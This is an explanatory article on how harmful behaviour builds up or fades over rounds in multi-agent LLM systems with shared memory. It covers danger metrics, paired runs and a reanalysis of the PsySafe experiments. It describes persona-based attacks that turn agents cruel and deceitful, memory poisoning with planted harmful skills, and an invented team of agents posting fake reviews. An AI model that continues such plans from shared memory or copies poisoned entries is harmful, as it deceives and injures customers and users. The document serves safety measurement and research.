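# How harmful behaviour builds up over rounds in LLM agent systems that share memory

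## What are agents, rounds and shared memory?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, that acts over several steps. Developers often use several agents for one job. For example, one drafts a plan, another carries it out and a third checks the result. Each agent needs information about what the others have done, so the software that runs them keeps a record. Shared memory is any record that more than one agent reads before acting.

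Shared memory lets the agents cooperate, but it also carries harmful messages from one agent to the rest. Once an agent writes down a plan to deceive or injure somebody, the other agents read it in the same round and in later ones. They may build on the plan or refuse to continue. Researchers study which happens, and whether the danger grows or shrinks as the agents keep working.

In an invented example, three agents work as a team at an online shop. The planner turns a request into steps, the coder writes a program to carry them out, and the reviewer checks the program. All three read from and write to one log. The shop's owner asks the team to raise the customer rating of a kettle, and the planner proposes a program that posts two hundred five-star reviews under the names of invented buyers.

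### What happens in a round

A round is one cycle in which each agent in the group takes a turn. In the kettle team, the planner goes first, then the coder, then the reviewer. Several software frameworks run rounds as a "group chat". In the version that Microsoft documents, an orchestrator (a fixed rule or another agent) picks the next speaker, that agent replies, and the orchestrator sends the reply to all the others. Each agent has its own session, which the orchestrator updates with the complete conversation before every turn. The simplest rule for picking speakers is round-robin, which Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes as participants taking turns to publish a message to all.

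A "round" can mean one agent's turn or a full cycle in which every agent speaks once. Microsoft's sample code for the round-robin rule counts each turn as a round, so nine rounds in a group of three agents make three full cycles. When an orchestrator picks speakers by what the conversation seems to need, one agent may speak twice before another has spoken, so the turns may not divide into full cycles.

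When an agent's turn comes, the model has only what the software sends it. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation again with each request. A beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but only until five minutes after the last request. The coder "remembers" round one only in the sense that the software sends the model the text of that round again.

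Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, write a turn as

$$x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid C, r).$$

Here $x$ is the agent's message, $C$ is the context visible to the agent, $r$ is its role, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The message is sampled from a probability distribution over possible replies, which depends on the context and the role. The software then adds $x$ to the record, so it becomes part of $C$ for later speakers. Wang and colleagues call this an observe–generate–update loop. Usually $\theta$ and $r$ stay the same between rounds, so if the coder behaves worse in round five than in round one, the cause must be a change in $C$ or random sampling.

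How much of the record goes into $C$ is a design choice. Wang and colleagues simulate Reddit-style discussion threads in three settings, where an agent receives only the message it is replying to, the whole branch of the thread above it, or everything so far. Other systems select what to include again each round. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one called RCR-Router, which scores stored items for importance, filters them by meaning and fits the selection within a length limit. In the kettle example, the choice matters because a reviewer that receives only the coder's program may see an ordinary script that reads reviews from a file and posts them, since the invented buyers appear only in the plan.

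### Three kinds of shared memory

Early frameworks mostly gave each agent its own memory and had the agents send one another messages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, reports that this caused repetition and fragmented context, and that later designs moved to stores and documents shared by the whole team. These became cluttered, agents competed to write to them, and there was no control over which role could read or change what. Three forms of shared memory are common, and what happens to a harmful message differs quite a lot between them.

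**The transcript** is the word-for-word record of earlier messages. Every agent adds to it by sending a message, and every agent with full visibility reads all of it. According to the documentation of AG2, another agent framework, all agents in a *GroupChat* contribute to a single thread and share the same context. Long transcripts are a problem because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and its recall gets worse well before that limit, an effect that Anthropic calls "context rot". A transcript usually lasts for one run of the system. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems that serve several users, the software appends raw messages to each agent's context during the run, and nothing carries over to the next scenario. Until the kettle team's run ends, though, the agents reread the planner's proposal in full at every turn.

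**The running summary** is a short text, rewritten after each message, that stands in for the transcript. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues the update is

$$M_t = \text{Summarize}(M_{t-1}, x_{t-1}),$$

so the new summary $M_t$ depends on the old summary and the latest message, and on nothing earlier. The model that writes the agents' messages also writes the summaries, under an instruction to stay below 80 words and to keep the key points and tone of the discussion. Each agent there keeps its own summary and receives it together with the message it is answering. Other systems share a single summary, and then one rewriting decides what everybody knows about the past.

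A summary loses exact wording and often loses who said what. It can also turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. For the kettle team, a fair-looking summary might read "the team is building a tool that posts customer reviews", which keeps the project but leaves out the fraud. Summarising doesn't always hide harm, though. A blunter summary, "the team plans to post fake reviews", would make the harm easier to notice than it was in a long plan.

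Some systems keep the original messages alongside the summary, and others don't. Commercial services offer a related operation, compaction, which runs when a conversation grows too long. AWS's *Compaction* explains that once the summary exists, the service drops every earlier message from later requests. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a variant that summarises only the older turns and keeps the recent ones word for word. In *PiSAs*, an agent's private notes replace the raw messages, but notes in the shared store are added to them, so the planner's proposal can reach the reviewer twice, as a message and as a note.

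**The searchable store** holds saved entries, and the software fetches the few most relevant ones for each new task. Agents may write to it directly, or the software may save their work automatically. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes a framework named MS that saves pairs of prompts and answers in a common pool, and *Toward Efficient Agents* adds that a language model scores each pair before it enters the pool. This check depends on what the score measures, and a score for usefulness could well let the kettle program through.

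An agent may read any entry that resembles its task. To measure resemblance, the software converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and picks the entries closest to the task. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that some systems instead use a weighted mix of relevance, recency and importance. The agent does not see what the search leaves out, such as the discussion around an entry or a later correction stored in a different entry.

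The store also lasts longest. Lin and colleagues stress that a bigger context window isn't lasting memory, because its contents don't automatically carry over into future sessions, whereas a harmful entry in a store can return in any number of them. They add that a system may distil such an entry into a general lesson, which then gets priority in the search and looks more authoritative than its source did. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a stored object can have no influence until it is retrieved. Months after the kettle case, a different team with a poorly rated toaster could receive "generate reviews and schedule them" as a method that worked.

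Larger systems keep several of these records. For instance, *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates individual agents' memory, the institution's shared memory and an archive.

### Continuation and refusal

Two tendencies of language models determine how a harmful record affects the agents that read it. The first is to continue whatever pattern the input contains, because developers begin by training models to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, the developer asks a multiple-choice question and also writes the opening of the answer, "The answer is (", and the model supplies the letter C. Only Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept an opening of this kind.

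A log seldom ends mid-sentence, so an agent continues it more loosely, by matching its tone, aims, and assumptions about what the team is there to do. Wang and colleagues call this "register-matching" when the language is hostile, since a model that reads hostile language may respond with hostility. In the kettle example, the log holds a plan and then a program, so the most natural next entry is a comment on the program. An objection to the whole project would break the pattern. The pull may be stronger when the harmful text appears to be the model's own. According to Anthropic's guide, a developer can write Claude's earlier replies in a conversation, so a model can be shown text as its own that it never produced.

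The second tendency is refusal. Developers further train most models to decline harmful requests, and these models may stop, object or propose something else when they recognise harm. Anthropic's interface reports a refusal as a separate reason for stopping, with a field for the category of policy behind it. In a group, a refusal written as a message goes into the log, and the next agent reads it. If the model merely stops and the software moves on to the next speaker, the log may not show that anyone declined.

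More harmful text in shared memory can make an agent either more or less likely to continue the harm, because whether the model recognises harm depends on what its input contains. Six entries about invented buyers make a stronger pattern to continue than one does, but they also make the fraud much harder to overlook. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how openly the record shows the harm, on the agents' instructions and on how the developer trained the model. Only experiments can show how much each factor matters.

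Refusals also become text in the log. An objection gives the next agent a reason to reconsider and a pattern to continue, so a group can settle into objecting much as it can settle into going along.

### Two courses for the kettle team

Suppose the team shares a transcript that every agent can read in full. In the first case, the other agents carry on. The transcript opens with the owner's request and the planner's proposal. The coder receives both entries, along with its instructions to write programs that carry out the plan, and writes the program. The reviewer, whose instructions are to check programs for errors, finds a date in the wrong format and reports it. Round one ends there, and each agent has done its job as described.

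In round two, the planner reads four entries. It adds the date to the list of repairs and, since the work is going well, also plans a batch of reviews for the toaster. The coder, whose input now includes its own earlier program, corrects the date and extends the code. The reviewer approves. The log now has seven entries. Every entry after the request is about how to post the invented reviews, and no agent has questioned whether to post them.

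In the second course, the first three entries are identical. But the reviewer writes that the buyers don't exist, that the reviews would deceive customers, and that the team should ask real buyers for their opinion. When round two begins, the planner can see its own proposal, the program and the objection. It drops the proposal and plans a polite e-mail to people who bought the kettle. The coder writes the mailing program and the reviewer accepts it.

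The two courses differ by one entry. In the second, the planner and the coder still behaved dangerously in round one, which researchers distinguish from a case in which every agent did. The process danger rate counts tasks with at least one dangerous agent, while the joint danger rate counts only tasks in which every agent is dangerous.

The proposal and the first program are still in the transcript after the objection, and an agent in round three will read them again. If a summary later shortens the log to "the team considered posting reviews and chose e-mail", it keeps the idea of posting reviews but omits the reason for the change.

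An objection does not guarantee a second round. Microsoft's documentation includes a sample orchestrator that ends the chat when the latest message comes from the approving agent and contains the word "approve". If a reviewer in that role wrote "I cannot approve this", the rule would end the chat before the planner could change course.

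## How is danger measured from round to round?

In the kettle team, two of the three agents behave dangerously before the reviewer objects, and none do in the next round. A single verdict on the whole run would hide that change, so researchers label each agent's behaviour in each round as dangerous or safe and count the labels. The joint and process danger rates come from *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers gave groups of agents cruel and deceitful personalities and let some groups talk for three rounds.

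### The joint and process danger rates

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of tasks, $|\mathcal{P}|$ the number of tasks, and $N$ the number of agents in the group. The behaviour of agent $i$ on task $p$ in round $r$ is $b^{(i)}_{p,r}$, and $B_{p,r}$ is the set of all $N$ behaviours on that task in that round. A classifier $f$ labels each behaviour, with $f(b)=1$ for dangerous and $f(b)=0$ for safe. Two indicators then describe the group:

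$$I_{JD}(B_{p,r}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(b)=1 \text{ for every } b \in B_{p,r}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad I_{PD}(B_{p,r}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(b)=1 \text{ for at least one } b \in B_{p,r}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The joint danger rate (JDR) and the process danger rate (PDR) are the averages of these indicators over all tasks:

$$JDR(r) = \frac{\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} I_{JD}(B_{p,r})}{|\mathcal{P}|}, \qquad PDR(r) = \frac{\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} I_{PD}(B_{p,r})}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

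These formulas, from the paper's Appendix B, give a PDR for every round, but the results tables list only one PDR for each experimental condition, alongside JDR for rounds one, two and three. The single PDR probably covers the whole conversation, because in the main text Zhang and colleagues count a task as process danger even if the agent that misbehaves later corrects itself. It would then be the share of tasks with a dangerous message in any round, which can't show a recovery because it can only stay level or rise as rounds are added.

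Group size also affects both rates. Suppose each agent behaves dangerously 60% of the time, independently of the others. A group of two then has a JDR of 36% and a PDR of 84%, while a group of five has a JDR of about 8% and a PDR of about 99%. The individual agents are equally dangerous in both groups, so a comparison of JDR between a two-agent system and a larger one partly reflects group size.

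### Ten tasks and two agents

Take an invented experiment in which two agents work on ten tasks for three rounds, and compare the first round with the last.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with both agents dangerous | 5 | 3 |
| Tasks with one agent dangerous | 3 | 5 |
| Tasks with neither agent dangerous | 2 | 2 |
| JDR | 50% | 30% |
| PDR for that round | 80% | 80% |
| Dangerous messages | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

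JDR falls by 20 points between rounds one and three, but the agents' behaviour improves less than that suggests. Eight of the ten tasks contain danger in round three, the same number as in round one, and the share of dangerous messages drops by only 10 points. JDR falls because there are two fewer tasks in which both agents are dangerous. If one agent refuses, the task no longer counts towards JDR, even if its partner keeps writing the fraudulent plan and the plan keeps accumulating in the log.

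A falling JDR is somewhat informative, since a group in which somebody objects is in a better position than one in which nobody does, but it doesn't measure recovery. The totals also don't show which tasks changed, and at least two quite different histories fit the table above.

| Round 1 → round 3 | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Both dangerous → both dangerous | 3 | 2 |
| Both dangerous → one dangerous | 2 | 1 |
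| Both dangerous → neither | 0 | 2 |
| One dangerous → both dangerous | 0 | 1 |
| One dangerous → one dangerous | 3 | 2 |
| Neither → one dangerous | 0 | 2 |
| Neither → neither | 2 | 0 |

In the first history, no task becomes safe. In the second, two of the eight dangerous tasks become safe, and the two tasks that started safe become dangerous. JDR, PDR and the share of dangerous messages are the same in both histories, so they can't distinguish a group that never recovers from one that recovers in some tasks and goes wrong in others.

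### Counting moves between danger and safety

To measure recovery, a researcher has to track each task from round to round. The recovery rate is the share of dangerous tasks that are safe in the next round, and the onset rate is the share of safe tasks that become dangerous. Each consecutive pair of rounds needs its own count, because a task can be dangerous in round one, safe in round two and dangerous again in round three. The researcher also has to track each agent. If only the planner is dangerous in round one and only the coder in round three, the task is in the "one dangerous" row both times, although one agent has recovered and the other has become dangerous.

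The safe label can also mislead, because a message can be harmless for reasons unrelated to recovery. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a half-finished harmful job and checked whether they completed it. The non-harmful outcomes include refusals and safe completions, but also failed attempts, unresolved replies and timeouts, so they warn against reading the total as a recovery rate. Their epidemiological model of spreading harm sorts agent sessions into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and "recovered" includes sessions that someone outside has reset or quarantined. A fall in infected sessions could therefore result from the agents' own behaviour or from intervention by the people supervising them.

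Work in 2025 and 2026 has begun to measure how danger develops over time, though mostly for single agents or chat sessions. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) comes closest to a full count of changes in agents' states. It classes agents as benign, infected or cured, and tracks the proportion that moves from each state to each other state in every round.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, measure danger step by step in single agents that use tools. They sort each step of a run into five risk levels, from safe to violated, and use 2,375 observed moves to estimate the probabilities of moving between levels. A safe agent stays safe at the next step 54% of the time and drifts to mild risk 32% of the time. If $\mathbf{P}$ is the matrix of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is the entry $[\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\text{violated}}$.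 They treat a violation as permanent, on the grounds that an email cannot be unsent. This makes sense for a data leak, but it means their method cannot represent an agent that stops and makes amends. Their finding that every agent left running forever will eventually violate safety also follows from how they set up the states.

Their figures also show how pooling tasks can mislead. Within each task category, a higher risk level means a higher chance of a violation. Over all tasks, however, an agent at mild risk has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, against 29.5% for an agent at critical risk. The order reverses because mild states occur mostly in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states are spread over all the categories, including system administration, where 4% of runs did so. JDR also averages over tasks, so a mixture of harmless and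 harmful requests can produce a trend that neither group shows on its own.

Other researchers measure the time to the first failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows conversations of up to ten turns and records the first turn at which the safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, drops below 2. It then estimates the share of conversations that are still safe after turn $t$ with the Kaplan–Meier formula from medical statistics:

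$$S_t = S_{t-1}\cdot\frac{m_t - f_t}{m_t}, \qquad S_0 = 1,$$

where $S_t$ is that share, $m_t$ is the number of conversations still safe just before turn $t$ and $f_t$ is the number that fail at that turn. Applied to the ten tasks, with any dangerous message as a failure, the curve drops to 20% after round one. In the second history it reaches zero by round three. In the first it stays at 20%, provided that the two safe tasks are also safe in round two. This separates the histories by their new failures, but the eight tasks that failed at once leave the calculation, so whatever they do afterwards has no effect on it.

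The risk of a first failure can vary from turn to turn, which a single average rate would not show. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies when models begin to give inconsistent answers under pressure, reports that the risk changes over the conversation and that abrupt shifts of topic are much more damaging than gradual ones.

Measures based on messages also miss danger in the searchable store. The self-poisoning rate, used in an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, does measure this danger. The experimenters planted eight harmful skills (saved procedures that an agent can reuse), removed them, and then measured the share of tasks in which the agent wrote and saved a new skill with the same pattern. At round five the rate was 68% for Qwen3, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to their baselines immediately. Deleting the planted skills is therefore a poor test of recovery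 unless someone also counts the copies the agent has made.

### What paired runs add

A round-by-round rate shows how much danger there was but not what caused it. Some tasks produce dangerous replies without any attack. In PsySafe, groups built with the AutoGen framework had a PDR of 31.2% on harmful requests before the experimenters interfered with the agents.

Violations can increase over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent with memory work through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, written as the energy company approached collapse. The cumulative number of safety violations, which can never fall, rose for this agent and also for one with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. A plot of the first agent alone would have suggested that its memory was making it worse.

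Paired runs deal with this. The experimenter runs the same task twice and changes one thing, the harmful input, so that the difference between the runs estimates its effect. Wang and colleagues keep the opening post, the shape of the discussion, the order of speakers and the random seed the same, and change only the instructions of the first agent to reply, which is hostile in one run and constructive in the other. For each opening post $s$ they compute

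$$\Delta\mu(s) = \mu\big(G^{(\text{toxic})}(s)\big) - \mu\big(G^{(\text{neutral})}(s)\big),$$

where $G$ is the finished discussion and $\mu$ is the average toxicity of its messages, leaving out everything the seeded agent wrote. The exclusion matters a lot. Without it the score would rise simply because the experimenters had told one agent to be rude. JDR and PDR have no such exclusion, so a group can score as dangerous partly because of the agent that somebody corrupted on purpose. Wang and colleagues also use pairs to measure the gap in behaviour behind summaries that look clean.

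When harm is labelled yes or no, paired cases can also be counted by how their outcomes differ. Wu and colleagues present the same harmful objective in two ways, as a direct request and as work that another agent has already begun. A case is "induced" if only the inherited work leads to harm and "suppressed" if only the direct request does. With $I$ induced and $S$ suppressed cases among $n$ pairs, the effect is $(I-S)/n$. Reporting $I$ and $S$ separately is better than reporting the difference alone, since ten induced and nine suppressed cases give the same difference as one induced and none suppressed, even though outcomes differ in 19 pairs in the first situation and only one in the second.

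They then apply an exact version of McNemar's test, which gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if each changed case were equally likely to go either way. With 20 scenarios, five induced cases and no suppressed ones make a difference of 25 percentage points, but chance would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues adapt the method to memory that grows. They freeze the agent's memory at several lengths, ask each frozen copy the same questions without saving the answers, and ask every question again with no memory. They attribute a violation to memory only if the run with memory is unsafe, the run without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. This rule excludes every case in which both runs are unsafe, even if memory made the answer worse.

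### Errors of judges and small samples

All these measures depend on the labels. PsySafe uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, as the judge, and the prompt contains an agent's reply followed by the question of whether that reply is dangerous. A message that is part of a harmful project can look innocent when read alone. In the kettle team, the judge would probably label the reviewer's report of a wrongly formatted date as safe, and the first round would then not count as joint danger.

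Zhang and colleagues compared this judge with one human evaluator, who held a bachelor's degree, on the small version of their task set. The human found slightly more danger, but both found that JDR for harmful requests fell between round one and round three, from 40.0% to 24.6% for the human and from 38.4% to 21.5% for the model. This comparison covers only totals, so it doesn't show whether the two marked the same tasks as dangerous. Two judges could each mark 30 of 60 tasks but choose entirely different ones, and a count of moves would then come out differently for each.

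Comparing a model judge's labels with human labels case by case is more informative. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), doctoral students with safety expertise and a model judge labelled the same 25 cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for cases from one model and 0.82 for cases from another. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 855 pairs and found about 91% agreement.

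Even a fairly accurate judge can make the measured rates too low or too high. If it misses 10% of dangerous messages at random, the measured JDR for two agents is 81% of its true value, because the judge must catch both messages. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe messages, a run in which two agents stay safe for three rounds has a 26% chance of being counted as process danger. Recovery counts are distorted most. When an agent is dangerous in every round and the judge misses 10% of its messages, 18% of consecutive pairs of labels will differ, and each difference will look like a recovery or a relapse.

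*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and finds that the judges often inflate attack success rates. It corrects for this by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. If a judge flags 40% of replies and is right about three-quarters of them, the corrected rate is 30%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back missed cases, which were the main error in PsySafe.

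Some experiments measure harm without a judge. Wu and colleagues use a protected log of agents' actions. For agents that use tools, Al-Tawaha and colleagues plant unique strings in credential files and search the output for them. These labels are reproducible, but they capture only the harms that the experimenters prepared for. An action log, for example, misses an agent that persuades another to do something harmful. The toxicity classifier of Wang and colleagues can also miss harm, since a polite plan to defraud customers might well score close to zero.

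Small samples also make some of PsySafe's danger rates imprecise. Its main comparison uses 859 tasks, 200 harmless and 659 harmful, but the experiments that vary the model, the attack or the defence use 125, of which 60 are harmless and 65 harmful. With 65 harmful tasks, a single task changes a danger rate by 1.5 points, and a JDR of 30% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The tables give no confidence intervals for the danger rates. Three rounds also allow only two round-to-round comparisons, and two of the four systems, MetaGPT and AutoGPT, ran for a single round, so their results can't show a trend.

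Later studies improve on only some of these points. Wang and colleagues use 200 pairs and report confidence intervals, but their simplest discussions are only four replies deep. Dhodapkar and Pishori have 357 runs but test their warning system on 72 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 11.8%, with an interval from 5% to 27%. Wu and colleagues ran each of their 20 scenarios once per condition, so the smallest difference they report between inherited work and a direct request, 5 percentage points, is a net change of one scenario.

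## Did danger rise or fall in the first round-by-round experiment?

Danger mostly fell in PsySafe, the experiment that introduced JDR and PDR. Researchers corrupted groups of agents, and the share of tasks on which every agent misbehaved was usually lower in round three than in round one. But one model became more dangerous with each round, many of the changes amount to one or two tasks, and the reason for the fall is less certain than the researchers suggest.

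### Harmful personalities

PsySafe (2024) used models from 2023, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its round-by-round results come from two systems, AutoGen and Camel. In AutoGen, a planner and an assistant take turns in a group chat, and both read the user's message. In Camel, a "task specifier" agent rewrites the user's request, then an "AI user" agent gives instructions and an "AI assistant" agent carries them out. Neither of these last two agents reads the original request.

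Zhang and colleagues used 859 tasks. The 200 ordinary tasks are harmless jobs, such as planning videos for a website, and are split evenly between general instructions and coding. The 659 dangerous tasks come from two public collections of harmful requests and cover 13 kinds of harm, from malware and fraud to legal and health advice. An agent can also behave dangerously on an ordinary task, for example by planning videos that deceive the website's visitors.

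To corrupt the agents, the researchers wrote a description of a cruel, deceitful and disloyal character with no moral scruples. They added an instruction to stay in character in every reply and, for dangerous tasks, an invented conversation that disguises the harmful aim. They placed this text in the user's message, in the agents' standing instructions, or in both (the paper's "hybrid attack", called the "combined attack" below).

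### The fall from round one to round three

Under the combined attack, JDR fell from round one to round three. The original tables list round three first, so danger can look as if it rose when they are read from left to right.

| JDR under the combined attack | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, ordinary tasks | 51.0% | 43.8% | 41.3% |
| AutoGen, dangerous tasks | 13.6% | 9.4% | 7.5% |
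| Camel, ordinary tasks | 40.3% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Camel, dangerous tasks | 32.3% | 26.5% | 24.4% |

In AutoGen, about 19 fewer ordinary tasks and 40 fewer dangerous tasks were jointly dangerous, meaning both agents behaved dangerously, in round three than in round one. Shares of 200 tasks should be multiples of half a percent, and 43.8% and 41.3% aren't, so a few ordinary tasks are probably missing from the count. The fall on dangerous tasks is too large to be noise. Even in the worst case, where no task was jointly dangerous in both rounds, about 90 tasks would have stopped being jointly dangerous and about 50 would have started, a split so uneven that chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. For ordinary tasks, the worst case is a split of roughly 100 to 81, which chance would produce about one time in six. The true probability is surely lower, since some tasks must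 have been jointly dangerous in both rounds, but the published totals don't show how many.

PDR was between 96.8% and 100% in all four rows, so almost every conversation contained something dangerous. But the share of tasks on which all the agents were dangerous together fell.

In AutoGen, joint danger was also much less common on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones, even though dangerous tasks had a higher PDR without an attack (31.2% against 2.0%). Apparently an agent with a cruel personality is more willing to sabotage an ordinary task than to help with an openly criminal one.

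### The explanation from safety training

Zhang and colleagues call the fall "self-reflection". They argue that the agents continue the harmful pattern at first, then recognise it and stop once enough dangerous text has built up in their memory to trigger the refusals that developers trained into the model.

The gap between ordinary and dangerous tasks supports part of this, and so does a questionnaire given to the agents. It has twelve statements about manipulation, callousness and vanity, with total scores from 12 to 108. When the attack came only through the user's message, AutoGen's agents averaged 51 on ordinary tasks but 32 on dangerous ones, close to their average of 31 on dangerous tasks without any attack. An openly harmful request seems to cancel much of the attack's effect. But the questionnaire has one score per condition rather than one per round, so it can't show that danger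 has to accumulate before agents refuse.

The example conversations are less convincing. In one, Camel's agents work on a request about identity theft. The AI assistant complies with two instructions and refuses the third, which fits the explanation. But the AI user gave a different instruction each time, so the assistant may have refused because of how the third was worded. In another, AutoGen's planner proposes a website that would mislead its users about privacy. The assistant refuses immediately, so one dangerous message was enough, and every later message shown is also a refusal.

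### Ten models and 125 tasks

The researchers repeated the combined attack with ten models, all in AutoGen, on the smaller set of 60 ordinary and 65 dangerous tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which both agents were dangerous in rounds one, two and three, calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Model | Ordinary (of 60) | Change, round 1 to 3 | Dangerous (of 65) | Change, round 1 to 3 |
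|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30, 28, 27 | −3 | 25, 18, 14 | −11 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 37, 31, 35 | −2 | 24, 25, 26 | +2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 | −2 |
| Gemini Pro | 25, 26, 27 | +2 | 33, 35, 15 | −18 |
| Claude 2 | 8, 0, 1 | −7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3, 1, 0 | −3 | 9, 7, 3 | −6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4, 8, 5 | +1 | 14, 10, 9 | −5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12, 8, 6 | −6 | 4, 6, 2 | −2 |
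| Vicuna-13b | 46, 53, 54 | +8 | 39, 43, 46 | +7 |
| InternLM-20b | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. As with Wu and colleagues' paired cases, even five tasks that all change in the same direction could be chance, and it takes at least six to pass the usual 5% threshold. Thirteen of the 20 changes in the table are of five tasks or fewer. For example, GPT-4 0613's increase on dangerous tasks, from 36.9% to 40.0%, is a change of two tasks.

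Of the seven larger changes, five are falls. Both rises belong to Vicuna-13b, whose JDR went from 76.6% to 90.0% on ordinary tasks and from 60.0% to 70.8% on dangerous ones. Vicuna is an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users shared, with little safety training. The explanation may therefore still hold, since a model that rarely refuses has few refusals for harmful text to trigger. Vicuna's agents also took on the harmful character almost completely, scoring 107 out of 108 on the questionnaire. If so, a growing record of harm makes models safer when they have had good safety training and more dangerous when they have had little.

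GPT-4 0613 is harder to explain. OpenAI had given it safety training, and with 24 jointly dangerous tasks in round one it had plenty of room to improve, but its JDR stayed level. GPT-4 Turbo's JDR on ordinary tasks was zero in every round, so it could not fall, even though at least one agent misbehaved at some point on 50 of the 60 tasks.

Gemini Pro's figures on dangerous tasks are also odd because joint danger barely moved between rounds one and two, then dropped by 20 tasks in round three. A gradual build-up of harmful text could cause this only if the agents tolerate such text up to some amount and then stop rather abruptly. Three rounds are too few to tell whether such a threshold exists.

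GPT-3.5 Turbo also behaved very differently in the two task sets. With the same system and combined attack, its JDR on dangerous tasks in round one was 13.6% for the full 659 tasks but 38.4% for the 65. Different weighting of the 13 kinds of harm can't explain the whole gap. The smaller set weights them equally, while the full set has three times as many malware requests as requests for legal opinions. But even if all the joint danger had come from the rarest kind of harm, equal weighting would raise 13.6% only to about 23%. Chance in the sample of 65 tasks could hardly explain the rest, so something else probably differed between the two experiments. The direction of change is the same in both, which is somewhat reassuring, but the levels are not reliable.

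### What happened when the attack was repeated

If harmful text in memory triggers refusals, more of it should make danger fall faster. One condition comes close to testing this. The researchers inserted the attack text again after every agent's message, so the transcript filled with hostile material much sooner. The table shows how many tasks were jointly dangerous in rounds one, two and three, using GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen throughout.

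| Where the attack text went | Ordinary (of 60) | Dangerous (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 23, 14, 9 | see below |
| User's message, repeated | 41, 34, 32 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Standing instructions | 10, 9, 13 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Both (combined attack) | 30, 28, 27 | 25, 18, 14 |
| Both, repeated | 43, 37, 44 | 29, 7, 2 |

The missing entry has a JDR of 13.1%, 2.6% and 2.6%. No whole number of tasks out of 65 gives these percentages, but 5, 1 and 1 out of 38 do, so this row may cover fewer tasks than the others.

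On dangerous tasks, joint danger under the repeated combined attack began slightly higher than without repetition, then fell from 44.6% to 3.1%. This fits the explanation that frequent attacks on dangerous tasks often trigger the model's safety mechanisms, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude.

On ordinary tasks, the repeated attack had no such effect. JDR was 71.6% in round one and 73.3% in round three, a difference of one task, with a dip in between. Their transcripts also filled up with dangerous text. In one published example, Camel's agents turn a request for website videos into a series of plans for misleading and exploiting viewers, and the AI assistant helps with each. So the amount of dangerous text can't be the trigger by itself.

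A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, in which agents refuse once they can see that the user's request itself is harmful, and repeated reminders make the harm harder to miss. This would also explain why joint danger on dangerous tasks started lower in the full AutoGen experiment. But the evidence for this version is also flawed, because the attack text differs between the two kinds of task. Only the dangerous version contains an invented conversation that disguises the aim. Repeating that conversation in the transcript could make it look more like a trick, and the agents may have reacted to that and ignored what they had written themselves.

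### Rival explanations

The agents may simply have drifted away from the character they were told to play. If a model follows an opening instruction less closely as the conversation grows, danger falls even though no agent has recognised a problem. The results on ordinary tasks fit this explanation fairly well. When the attack came once, in the user's message, joint danger fell from 23 tasks to 9. When it was in the standing instructions, which developers train models to follow throughout a conversation, danger didn't fall. Repeating the user's message kept danger high, but it still fell from 41 tasks to 32, so fading can't be the only cause even there. The explanation fails completely on dangerous tasks, where repeating the instruction made danger fall faster.

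There is separate evidence that models drift out of assigned characters over long conversations. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one. Over time, the characters became less convincing and the models refused more unsafe requests, approaching the rate of a model with no character to play. The conversations consisted of interview questions or everyday requests for recipes and travel plans, so safety improved without a build-up of dangerous text.

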